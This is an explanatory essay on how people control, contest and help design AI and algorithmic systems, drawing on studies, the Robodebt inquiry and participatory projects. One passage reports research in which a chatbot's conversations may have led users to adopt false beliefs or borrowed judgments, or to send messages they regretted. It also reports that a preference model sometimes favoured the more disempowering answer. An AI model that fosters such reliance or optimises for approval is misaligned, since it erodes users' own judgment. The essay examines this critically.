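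Bohlen and colleagues also showed half the participants graphs of how the model used each piece of information. The graphs did not significantly affect how many people chose the model (64% with the graphs and 60% without) or how accurate participants were. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and participants may not have studied the graphs. Still, letting people change a prediction did more to persuade them to choose the model than explaining the prediction did.

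### Controls that do nothing

If people care so little about how much control they have, they may also be satisfied with none. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested this with an experimental social media feed. People were happier with the feed when it had settings, whether the settings worked or responded at random. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random.

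A control like this is a placebo. It may be defensible when it persuades people to use a model that forecasts better than they do. But a person who believes they have hidden upsetting posts will still see them, and may stop looking for a setting that works. The control can also mislead designers, because higher satisfaction looks like evidence that it is useful.

One remedy is to show users the effects of their settings. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mock-up, based on TikTok, in which users could adjust how much five kinds of data affected their recommendations, including their searches, their stated interests and their friends' activity. A coloured icon on each video showed which kind had influenced it most, so someone who gave more weight to their viewing habits should have seen more green icons. A "data diary" linked users'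 actions to later changes in the feed.

In interviews, the 19 people who tried the mock-up said such features helped them understand how their actions affected what they saw. This is evidence of how people react to the idea, but a mock-up can't show whether they would get better recommendations. The icons would also need checking, because a company could make an icon change colour without changing the recommendations.

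### When a person and an AI do better together

A person with an AI can outperform someone working unaided and still do worse than the AI would have done alone. The stricter test compares the pair with whichever of the two is better:

gain from combining = performance together − the better of (person alone, AI alone)

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied this test to 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the meta-analysis that Wilson and colleagues cite. The average loss from combining humans and AI was about a quarter of a standard deviation (−0.23).

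Two of the experiments show how a person and an AI together can outperform either alone when the person is more accurate, but do worse than the AI alone when the AI is more accurate. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who were good at identifying birds could also tell when to ignore the AI, while people who could barely spot a fake review had no good basis for overruling it.

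The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so their averages describe older systems and may not hold for current ones. The pattern may still matter, because as AI becomes better than people at more tasks, more human-AI combinations will resemble the hotel review case unless the person contributes something the AI lacks.

Bohlen and colleagues' more recent results fit this pattern. Even the participants who could freely adjust the model's predictions did worse than the model alone, with an average error of 100 bicycles compared with about 80. Yet 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions. Some may have had insight, but others were probably lucky, because small random changes to 20 predictions will sometimes reduce the average error.

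A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested AI support for experts on a much larger scale, with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists supported by AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but this difference could be due to chance.

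The trial is strong evidence for AI-supported screening as a whole, which found more cancers than standard screening, but it doesn't isolate what the radiologists contributed. The AI highlighted suspicious areas and also determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. No group of women had their scans read by the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI or sometimes overruled it wrongly.

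### The cost of disagreeing

Users with something to add may still not challenge an AI's interpretation if doing so takes too much effort. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *JudgmentLens* that keeping someone "in the loop" isn't enough in that case. Their tool helps people without legal training read court judgments. It produces a summary, a timeline, a diagram of the court's reasoning and a table of the evidence that the court accepted or rejected. Each item links to the relevant passage in the judgment, whereas a reader who doubts an ordinary chatbot's answer may have to search the whole document again.

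Sixteen readers used JudgmentLens for one 14-page Chinese theft judgment and an ordinary PDF reader for another, with the order and the cases balanced across the group. They finished in 10.4 minutes on average with the tool and 14.7 without it, and found the work less demanding with the tool. They rated their understanding of the judgment at 5.5 out of 7 with the tool and 4.0 without it, but the difference in their comprehension test scores, 8.8 out of 10 with the tool and 7.8 without it, could be due to chance.

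The readers then tried a third judgment with a PDF and DeepSeek, a general-purpose chatbot. One reader "did not know what to ask" because they couldn't tell which points mattered. A chatbot that accepts any question therefore leaves the user to work out what is worth asking. When the readers compared all three methods, they gave JudgmentLens 6.2 out of 7 for control, the chatbot 5.1 and the PDF alone 2.5. Yet they rated the PDF alone as the easiest to verify. Their sense of control may have reflected how easily they could find their way around the case. The readers always used the chatbot last and on a different judgment, so these ratings are impressions rather than a fair comparison.

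JudgmentLens makes an AI's account easier to check, though one reader found that a link opened several passages and had to read them all to find the right one. The study doesn't show whether readers would catch more mistakes, because the researchers had checked the material beforehand and did not systematically plant errors in it. A better test would plant errors, as Neely suggests doing for reviewers.

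### When users like handing over control

Some users ask an AI to decide for them even though they could easily disagree with it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to look for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a conversation rarely reveals what the person did afterwards.

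Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports them in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

Some people asked Claude for complete messages to send to a partner or a date, sometimes with instructions on when to send them, and appeared to send them as written. Some of them later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". They had plenty of formal control, since they had chosen the goal and could have edited every word, but they seldom pushed back on Claude's suggestions.

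Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated the conversation favourably, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false.

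These ratings are limited because they apply to whole conversations, come from users who chose to give them, and can't show how the same people would have rated a different answer. The lower ratings after a regretted action are also partly a result of the method, since the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret. These limits don't make approval a good measure of benefit. Developers who train a model to earn favourable ratings may encourage the behaviour that Sharma and colleagues worry about. In a separate test on invented prompts, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer sometimes favoured the more disempowering one, even though its training had also aimed at honesty and harmlessness.

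Handing over a task isn't always a loss. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who relies on satellite navigation may lose the ability to navigate by the stars without becoming less able to live by their values. Losing a skill matters more if the person needs it to judge the AI's advice or to work out what they want.

### When a user's change improves the result

Giving users control is most likely to improve a result when they have relevant information that the system lacks. Dietvorst's participants had the same nine facts as the model and no special expertise, so they had little to add. Company forecasters can have more to add if, for example, they know that a big customer is about to leave. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments made forecasts more accurate, while their small ones were unnecessary.

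A cap of 10 percentiles on changes to a forecast protects it from people who are guessing, but it would also stop an expert from making a larger correction for good reason. Another option is to let people choose the model or its settings before the forecast is made. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), forecasters who have this choice may be more satisfied and make fewer changes later. They don't always choose the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst.

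People who know they should follow an algorithm may still override it to protect their reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a theoretical model of workers who want to convince their employer that they are skilled. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, an override would be a sign of skill, so unskilled workers would start overriding it too. Under the model's assumptions, the firm can never get its workers to use the algorithm efficiently. An employer who admires independence may therefore get more overrides and worse decisions.

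When users have no information beyond what the system uses, as when predicting strangers' test scores, giving them control mostly makes them more comfortable and more willing to use the system. This can still be worthwhile if the system performs better than they do, but it is a poor reason to trust their changes.

Personal decisions are different because the right answer depends partly on what the user wants. The charity's manager can't use a forecasting record to decide how much extra to pay so that two volunteers can attend. Users have the most to contribute to decisions like this, yet Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of disempowerment potential on personal topics. In their scheme, a conversation about values gets the safest rating if the AI helps the user clarify what they care about and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. If the user needs to write a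 difficult message to a partner, for example, the AI could ask what they want to say before drafting it.

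## How affected people contest a decision

When a reviewer lets a wrong decision through, such as the benefits refusal that overlooked the unpaid wages, the claimant can't edit it as a user could. They can contest it, which means challenging the decision in a way that obliges someone to reconsider it. A challenge that puts things right has six steps:

1. The claimant learns of the decision and that AI helped to make it.
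2. The agency gives reasons that the claimant can act on.
3. The claimant adds facts missing from the file, such as bank statements that show when the wages stopped.
4. Someone with the authority to change the decision reconsiders it.
5. The agency pays what it owes and repairs any other harm.
6. The agency notices that similar complaints keep arriving and fixes the cause.

A claimant can get their money without the last step, but the next person whose employer stops paying wages will receive the same letter.

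### Notice and reasons

A claimant who doesn't know that software drafted their decision letter will probably assume that a caseworker misread the file. They may get their own case corrected, but they have no reason to ask whether the software makes the same mistake in every similar claim.

To find out what people need once they know about an algorithmic decision, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each read an invented letter from their own city, which said the city had found that they were renting illegally and had used AI to investigate such cases. The letter gave a first warning, mentioned fines of up to €21,750 and allowed six weeks to object by phone. The researchers based the scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed but had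 not put into use as of January 2024. The system would estimate how likely a reported home was to be an illegal rental, and civil servants would decide whether to investigate.

All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. An information sheet listed the factors that had raised their risk score, led by the street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5). Participants found this useless because they could not dispute a street code. They wanted to know which rule they had broken and what the evidence was.

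Yurrita and colleagues draw on a distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. An explanation describes how the system produced its output, and a justification shows that the decision follows from a rule. If the agency tells our claimant that "reason for leaving" contributed most to their score, it has given an explanation. If it says it refused the claim because they left voluntarily without good cause, it has given a justification, which they can answer with the bank statements.

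Technical detail helped few of the people interviewed. Those who knew little about AI mostly didn't care how the system worked, because they couldn't see what they would do with the information. Those who knew more were interested in the data, and the people who wanted to question how the developers had built the model were mainly those who had worked on fairness in AI. But sometimes a person needs to check the calculation itself. A teacher can't show that a performance score is wrong without being able to check how the software arrived at it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a 2017 American court case about such software as an example of people needing enough information to "meaningfully challenge" a decision.

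### Adding facts, and what it costs

Some facts are much easier to prove than others. Participants in a study by Yurrita and colleagues reasoned that if they had rented out their home with a licence, they could produce the licence, but if they had never rented it out, they would have to prove that something hadn't happened. Some of them began to question the algorithm itself as well as its result, but only in the second situation.

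They also thought it unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One suggested that the city contact people before sending any warning, so that they could explain themselves. This would take staff time, but it would catch some false accusations before they frightened anyone.

Formal appeals can be slow and expensive. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports fees and waiting times for the Australian tribunal that reviews government decisions. Appeals about benefits are free, but some other kinds cost between $1,121 and $3,496. From July 2023 to May 2024, the median case took 16 weeks if it involved Services Australia, the benefits agency, and 127 weeks if it involved the Department of Home Affairs, which handles migration. Sixteen weeks is a long time to live without an income. Many people with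 a good case may therefore never appeal, which makes the number of appeals a poor guide to the number of mistakes. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* (2025) opened an inquiry into, among other things, why people don't challenge benefits decisions.

Many of the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed wanted help from an independent third party who understood both the law and the technology. A few described contesting a decision as a fight, largely because the official they deal with has more power and usually knows more.

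### Reconsideration by someone with authority

A second official who reads the same file and sees the same AI output may simply agree with it. Automation bias can affect an appeal as well as the original review, and the second official has a colleague's judgment to defer to in addition to the software's. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, ask whether the person who hears an appeal may rely on information from the algorithm at all. A ban seems too strict if the information is accurate and relevant, but an official who hasn't yet seen the AI's conclusion can more easily notice what it missed.

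Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, asks on what grounds anyone can contest a decision if the algorithm worked as programmed. The scope of the review also matters, because an official who checks only whether the software followed its instructions will miss a bad rule.

Australia's tribunal has a broader job, called merits review. The Ombudsman explains that the tribunal makes a fresh decision in place of the agency's and can consider evidence the agency never had. A court usually considers only whether the agency decided lawfully and, if it didn't, sends the case back for a new decision. Merits review would suit our claimant, whose problem is a missing fact.

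People generally prefer a human to hear their challenge. Those Yurrita and colleagues interviewed thought a person could deal with grey areas, whereas an AI would be unable to change the result. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people prefer a human because they expect one to be easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire to control their own lives also had a stronger preference for human review. This preference is weak evidence that humans correct more mistakes, because a reviewer who is open to influence may listen to new facts but may also favour whoever argues best.

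A conjoint experiment can help separate these motives. Researchers show people pairs of invented options with randomly varied features, then infer from the choices how much each feature matters. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) applies this method to AI hiring systems. The features include how many qualified applicants each system wrongly rejects and whether a rejected applicant can ask a human to look again. Stating the error rate lets researchers test whether applicants want an appeal for any reason other than correcting errors.

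The experiment also distinguishes an appeal from an opt-out, which lets an applicant ask for human evaluation from the outset. Applicants who opt out have to guess whether the AI will misjudge them. Those who appeal don't have to guess, because they can appeal only after being rejected.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against people who had received welfare payments, many of whom it wrongly accused of having been overpaid. It used simple arithmetic rather than what most people now call AI, but it is an unusually well-documented case in which the process for contesting decisions failed. Much of the documentation comes from a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, whose *Report* (2023) contains its findings and 57 recommendations.

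According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, the scheme began in the 2015–16 federal budget. The Department of Human Services took people's annual income from tax records and averaged it over the year. But Australian law bases most benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, and the average can be very different:

averaged fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000, then earns nothing and receives benefits for the other half. The formula spreads this income evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight. The student then appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and to owe money, although they reported their income correctly. A researcher who wrote an expert report for the inquiry explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people without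 standard full-time hours.

Officials had reason to expect this. A summary of the inquiry's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand. Internal lawyers also warned that year that such debts might not be consistent with the law. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that their income had been regular.

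The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how people had to disprove their debts, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The department could have compelled employers and banks to produce these records, but relied instead on people who might no longer have them.

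People who took Robodebt debts to the tribunal often won. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript from Parliament, dates the first of five rulings against the scheme to 8 March 2017. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the tribunal was not satisfied with averaged debts in 431 cases, though the minister told Parliament 424, and accepted averaging in 114. By the newspaper's count, people won on this point about 79% of the time. However, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, so there was less than one such ruling for every 900 victims.

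The wins didn't stop the scheme. Each ruling settled only the case before the tribunal, and the inquiry found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The tribunal didn't publish rulings from its first level of review. If the department had appealed, the cases would have moved to the second level and become public, but it didn't appeal, so other people with averaged debts had no easy way of learning that hundreds had already won.

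The rulings didn't reliably reach the people running the scheme either. The inquiry found that neither responsible department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions and alerting senior officials to important ones. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that these debts were not legally enforceable.

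A court case might have settled sooner whether income averaging was valid. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the department was advised that one woman had a "very good" chance of winning her case. The department then recalculated her debt using her actual income instead of letting the test case proceed. This gave her a remedy but ended a case that could have helped everyone else. A former general manager told the inquiry that the department still considered averaging valid at the time, but that doesn't explain why it avoided a case that, if he was right, it should have won.

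The government scaled back the scheme in November 2019, two years and eight months after the first tribunal ruling against it, and the Federal Court found it unlawful soon afterwards. A class action followed, and the government reduced the averaged debts to zero. A Federal Court judge later concluded that much of the hardship could have been avoided if the government had followed the tribunal's decisions or appealed against them.

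Better record-keeping would have helped, but might not have been enough. The department had its own analysis and legal advice before the scheme began, and according to the inquiry, the government chose to "double down" in early 2017, after the problems had become apparent. An agency that wants to keep a system can ignore complaints as easily as it ignores advice. This is a good reason to publish adverse rulings and require agencies to respond to them, so that outsiders can see whether the agency has complied.

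The inquiry called for a plain explanation of any automated process, a clear path to review, and no debt recovery while a debt is in dispute unless the law expressly allows it. It also recommended that the agencies tell senior officials about significant rulings and that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions on benefits.

Progress since then has been uneven. When the Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024, only two had an agency-wide approach to learning from tribunal decisions, and neither had published it. In October that year, the Department of Social Services announced that it would keep using its own interpretation of the law to review a different group of debts, despite an August tribunal decision that cast doubt on its method. This time the department made its disagreement public. The department also usually stays out of the first level of tribunal review, which the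 Administrative Review Council notes is meant to be informal and quick, so no one from the department is there to hear what went wrong.

People affected by a faulty system may also have to compare cases for themselves. Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study mostly wanted to sort out their own case alone, but thought challenging the algorithm would work better as a group. One said they wouldn't try to discredit the system over a single letter, but might if many people had received letters. A group can compare cases, spot a repeated error and attract press attention. Australia's class action suggests that the participants were right about group challenges.

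### Recourse

Some research on algorithmic decisions is about a different kind of help, called recourse. Recourse lets a person get a different result by changing something about themselves or their circumstances. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this invented rule, in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 20:

score = income − 2 × debt

An applicant who earns £28,000 and has £6,000 of debt scores 28 − 12 = 16, and the bank refuses the loan. If they pay off £2,000 of the debt, they will score 28 − 8 = 20 and get the loan. Telling them this gives them recourse, but it assumes the bank has the right facts and a reasonable rule. If £3,000 of the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, their correct score is 28 − 6 = 22. The applicant should then contest the decision rather than pay off debt to make up for the bank's mistake.

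Good recourse is harder to provide than this arithmetic suggests. Ji describes how researchers have added requirements over time. The advice should concern things people can control, so it shouldn't depend on their age. It should also be achievable. An applicant told to pay off a credit card, for example, may borrow from a relative and so just move the debt elsewhere. Some philosophers go further and argue that people should be able to reverse such decisions in a range of circumstances, rather than overturn a single refusal.

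Recourse would not have helped the student accused under Robodebt. The income was years old and correctly reported, so the student had nothing to change.

### Ji's objection

Ji calls recourse a major advance but objects that it usually begins after someone has set the goal, such as a loan, a job or a university place. Recourse helps people reach that goal but doesn't address how the goal came to seem worth pursuing.

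This is part of what Ji calls the "illusion of opting". The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for big decisions that change the person making them, are often irreversible, and leave that person aware of the life they didn't choose. She contrasted it with drifting, in which someone takes small steps without noticing that they are committing themselves. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. For example, a student may choose computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to. If a university's software then tells the student which grade to improve to win a place, the recourse may work perfectly and also commit them further to a choice they never really examined.

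One reply to Ji is that contestation can reach further than recourse. Yurrita and colleagues include challenges to a system's goal, its data and the decision to automate. Even interviewees who knew little about AI questioned whether the city could legally use it and whether the city's policy was an appropriate basis for the decision. The tribunal members who rejected averaging also rejected a method, but one debt at a time. Still, Yurrita's interviewees put their own case first, which lends Ji some support. They were also highly educated people reacting to an imaginary letter, and a few said they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the interview. People with less time or education may find it even harder to look beyond their own case.

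But in many cases the goal isn't in doubt. Someone who needs benefits to pay the rent hasn't drifted into wanting them, and would gain little from being asked to reconsider. Ji's objection is much stronger for careers and education, where people may still be working out what they want.

Ji's proposals include "counterfactual reparation", in which institutions would record the assumptions behind AI recommendations, let people revisit decisions, and give them a second chance when a recommended path fails. This is close to contestation over a longer period, but the remedy is much harder to work out. A benefits agency can calculate what it owes a claimant, whereas no one can say with much confidence what a graduate would have done with the three years they spent on the wrong degree.

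People could question a system's goal more easily before the system is in use. One person Yurrita and colleagues interviewed suggested that the city hold half-hour video calls in the early stages with people the system might affect, and show them the possible models, data and harms.

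## How people take part in designing the system and its rules

By the time a person can contest a decision, others have already determined how most of the system works. Suppose a benefits agency wants software to select claims for its fraud investigators. Someone must make at least five choices before the software scores any claims, and claimants may know something relevant to each choice.

| Choice | In this case | What claimants might know |
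|---|---|---|
| Whether to build it | Fraud software, or a clearer claim form | Many people misread question 12 |
| What to predict | Fraud, or any overpayment | Most overpayments are honest mistakes |
| Which data to use | Records of past investigations | Investigators used to concentrate on a few neighbourhoods |
| What threshold to set | How high a score triggers an investigation | An investigation can hold up the rent money for weeks |
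| When to stop | How many false accusations are too many | Some people give up their claim instead of complaining |

The threshold may look like a technical setting, but it involves a trade-off between people. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. With a low threshold, the software flags 150 of those and 1,000 honest claims. With a high threshold, it flags 100 fraudulent claims and 200 honest ones. The cost of choosing the low threshold is:

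extra honest claims investigated per extra fraud caught = (1,000 − 200) ÷ (150 − 100) = 16

A statistician can calculate the 16 but has no special authority to say whether it is acceptable. The answer depends on how much fraud costs, how badly an investigation hurts an honest claimant, and how much weight each deserves.

### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked kinds of public participation on a ladder by how much power they give people. Maas and Moreno Inglés describe the ladder's three levels in *Beyond Participatory AI* (2024). The lowest is non-participation, in which officials educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. The middle level is tokenism, in which officials may consult people but give their views little weight. The highest is citizen power, which ranges from sharing decisions with the authorities to controlling the whole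 process.

At the bottom of the ladder of participation, a benefits agency that scores claims for fraud would send claimants a leaflet explaining why its fraud threshold is fair. One level up, it would survey them about the threshold but still set it as planned. Claimants would begin to have power if their representatives sat on the committee that sets the threshold and had enough votes to block a proposal. They would have more if the agency let a claimants' panel choose the threshold within an agreed budget for investigations. With full control, claimants could also decide that the agency shouldn't score claims at all.

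A higher rung isn't always better. Taxpayers also have a stake in catching fraud, and a panel of only claimants could set the threshold so high that the software never flagged anyone. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) use a similar scale in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, from consulting people to letting them own the process, and they don't assume that every project should aim for ownership. People can also have different amounts of power over different choices. Claimants who help set the threshold have real influence over it, even if nobody asked them the larger question of whether to build the software.

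### What projects let people decide

Most research projects that call themselves participatory stay low on this scale. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 papers on AI projects designed with participatory methods. Every project let people influence the user interface, such as how the system explains its output. Only 8 involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them conclude that AI was the wrong solution. Only 8 took their input on the model itself, such as its features or decision threshold.

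Contact with participants was often brief. In 68 of the 80 projects, researchers asked people about their preferences or values, using methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, and 57 of those projects did so only once. Project leaders chose most participants themselves in 74 projects. Three projects kept community members involved from start to finish.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the people behind these papers, and many had wanted to do more. Company researchers had to fit their projects to management's targets, while academics had to publish quickly and fund their students. One interviewee said "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was still better than nothing. Two hours can help if a participant points out a problem that the team missed and can still fix, but by then the team has usually settled the system's purpose.

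Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects is more encouraging. Mushkani counted each project at every stage where people took part: 85 in formulating the problem, 72 in governance and 57 in evaluation, but only 16 in training the model and 9 in developing it. Communities led 39 of the projects, and only 6 were public consultations.

The two studies selected projects differently, and Mushkani's requirement of documented influence would exclude much of what Delgado and colleagues found. The atlas is also incomplete, because Mushkani relied on public documents and searched mainly in English and German. More than half of its projects are in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Kenya. The counts are therefore better evidence of where participation happens than of how common it is.

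Both studies found little participation in building the model. One likely reason is that people can discuss a goal or a rule in ordinary language, but training a model takes technical skill. This low participation matters because technical work can change what people agreed on. For example, claimants and officials might agree that the software should look for fraud, but the data team might then train it on past overpayments because those were the only records available.

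### WeBuildAI: models that vote for people

Asking people about every decision would be impractical, so some researchers build a model of each person's views and use its predictions in place of their answers. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food from shops and caterers. When a donor called, a dispatcher picked a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drove the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers often chose convenient recipients, and 20% of the recipients received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to reduce the workload and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance a recipient's need against the length of the drive.

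The twenty-three participants (counting a married couple as one) were the charity's staff, donors and volunteers, and people from the organisations that receive the food. Lee and colleagues first chose the factors that the software would consider. They started with factors mentioned in earlier interviews and kept the most common ones that had reliable data. These included travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient organisation's area, the number of people the organisation served and the time since it last received a donation.

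Each participant then chose which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. For example, one might be 10 minutes away in a comfortable area and the other 40 minutes away in a poor one. Participants answered 40 to 50 such questions in the first session, and 13 of them later answered another 50 to 100.

The software used these answers to fit a model of each person's preferences, which gives every recipient a score:

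score = (weight₁ × factor₁) + (weight₂ × factor₂) + …

Fitting the model means finding the weights that best account for the person's choices. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the method adds random variation to the scores. Under the model, a person usually picks the higher-scoring recipient, and does so more reliably when the gap between the scores is large.

Suppose a volunteer's answers produce a weight of 3 for poverty and −2 for travel time, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A distant pantry in a poor area, with a poverty value of 0.8 and a travel time value of 0.9, scores (3 × 0.8) − (2 × 0.9) = 0.6. A nearer pantry in a better-off area, with a poverty value of 0.4 and a travel time value of 0.2, scores (3 × 0.4) − (2 × 0.2) = 0.8. The volunteer's model ranks the nearer pantry higher, even though poverty has more weight than travel time.

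Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each factor directly. They then compared these rules with their fitted models and chose whichever represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model and five their own rule. One man trusted his own rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers to new questions and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought that policy should come from principles rather than from individual cases.

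Writing a rule and comparing pairs could also bring out different values in the same person. One of the charity's staff favoured recipients in poor areas when she wrote a rule, but thought about daily operations and paid more attention to travel time when she compared pairs. She kept the model fitted to her comparisons because she considered it more realistic. How researchers ask people for their values can therefore influence which values they get.

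### Adding up the votes

Whenever a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with a voting rule called the Borda count. If there are *m* options, a voter's first choice gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to 0. With three options, that means 2, 1 and 0 points:

| Voter | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
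|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **2** | **3** |
| **Total if the third voter counts twice** | | **4** | **3** | **5** |

Option A wins with 4 points if all votes count equally. If the third voter's vote counts twice, option C wins with 5, even though no one's preferences have changed. Whoever sets the weights determines how much power each voter has and can therefore decide the result.

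In Pittsburgh, the participants helped decide how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought this should depend on the group's role. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. They favoured the staff because the staff run the operation and know most about it. But only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 of every 100 votes, while each of the eight people from recipient organisations had 3. The staff's models emphasised travel time and the time since the last donation more than the others' models did, so the voting weights probably made the algorithm emphasise these factors more.

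A dispatcher still made the final choice from a list of the twelve highest-scoring recipients. The list also showed how each group had ranked them. Most participants liked this because a dispatcher might know something the software didn't, such as which recipient makes peach pies.

To test the algorithm, the researchers ran it on 1,760 donations that the charity had already placed over five months in 2018. *WeBuildAI* compares the results using the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all. The dispatchers' choices scored 68 and the algorithm's 42. Under the algorithm, the half of the recipients with the fewest donations would have received about 20% of the total, up from 5%. The algorithm also favoured poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6%, compared with 18.3% for the dispatchers'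 choices. Yet its median trip would have been shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

The algorithm did well, but the study doesn't show that participation was the reason. The researchers compared the algorithm with busy dispatchers and with random choice, but not with one that programmers designed on their own. A simple formula combining poverty and distance might have done just as well. The researchers also ran the test on past records, with only some of the constraints dispatchers face. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, 412 Food Rescue later found a tool called Suggested Nonprofits valuable, but that doesn't mean participants' models are still used to vote on donations.

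The stronger argument for the method is that it made the trade-off between need and distance explicit and gave several groups a say in it. Staff learned, for instance, that they disagreed about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than staff had assumed.

Participants in *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) had more control over what the algorithm considered than those in WeBuildAI, where the researchers made the final selection of factors. A citizens' committee defined the kinds of impact that matter for a public budget, and its categories became settings in the algorithm that determined which projects received money. Each participant then got a "voting receipt" listing what their share of a virtual budget had paid for.

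### Public input into general-purpose models

The case for public input also applies to AI models that people use worldwide, but it is much harder to say who should take part. Companies that build these models publish documents describing how the models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In Constitutional AI, a training method, a model gives feedback based on a list of written principles, so people can change the model's behaviour by changing the principles.

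In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues tested whether the public could write the principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, recruited about 1,000 American adults, who could vote on existing rules or add their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the group as roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography.

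Anthropic then trained a model on the public's principles. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that it showed less social bias than a model trained on the standard principles, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its overall performance as equal or even better. These results weaken the argument that public input must make a model worse, although they come from a single experiment with a model from 2023. Such an experiment doesn't give the public lasting power, because even if it succeeds, the company can write the next constitution itself.

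OpenAI has used public input to change the rules for models it has released. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their rankings. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, and people agreed with the AI about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

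The 80% figure may overstate how much people agreed with the Spec itself. Participants never reviewed the whole document, and the AI that applied it had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so people could disagree only about subjects the company had raised.

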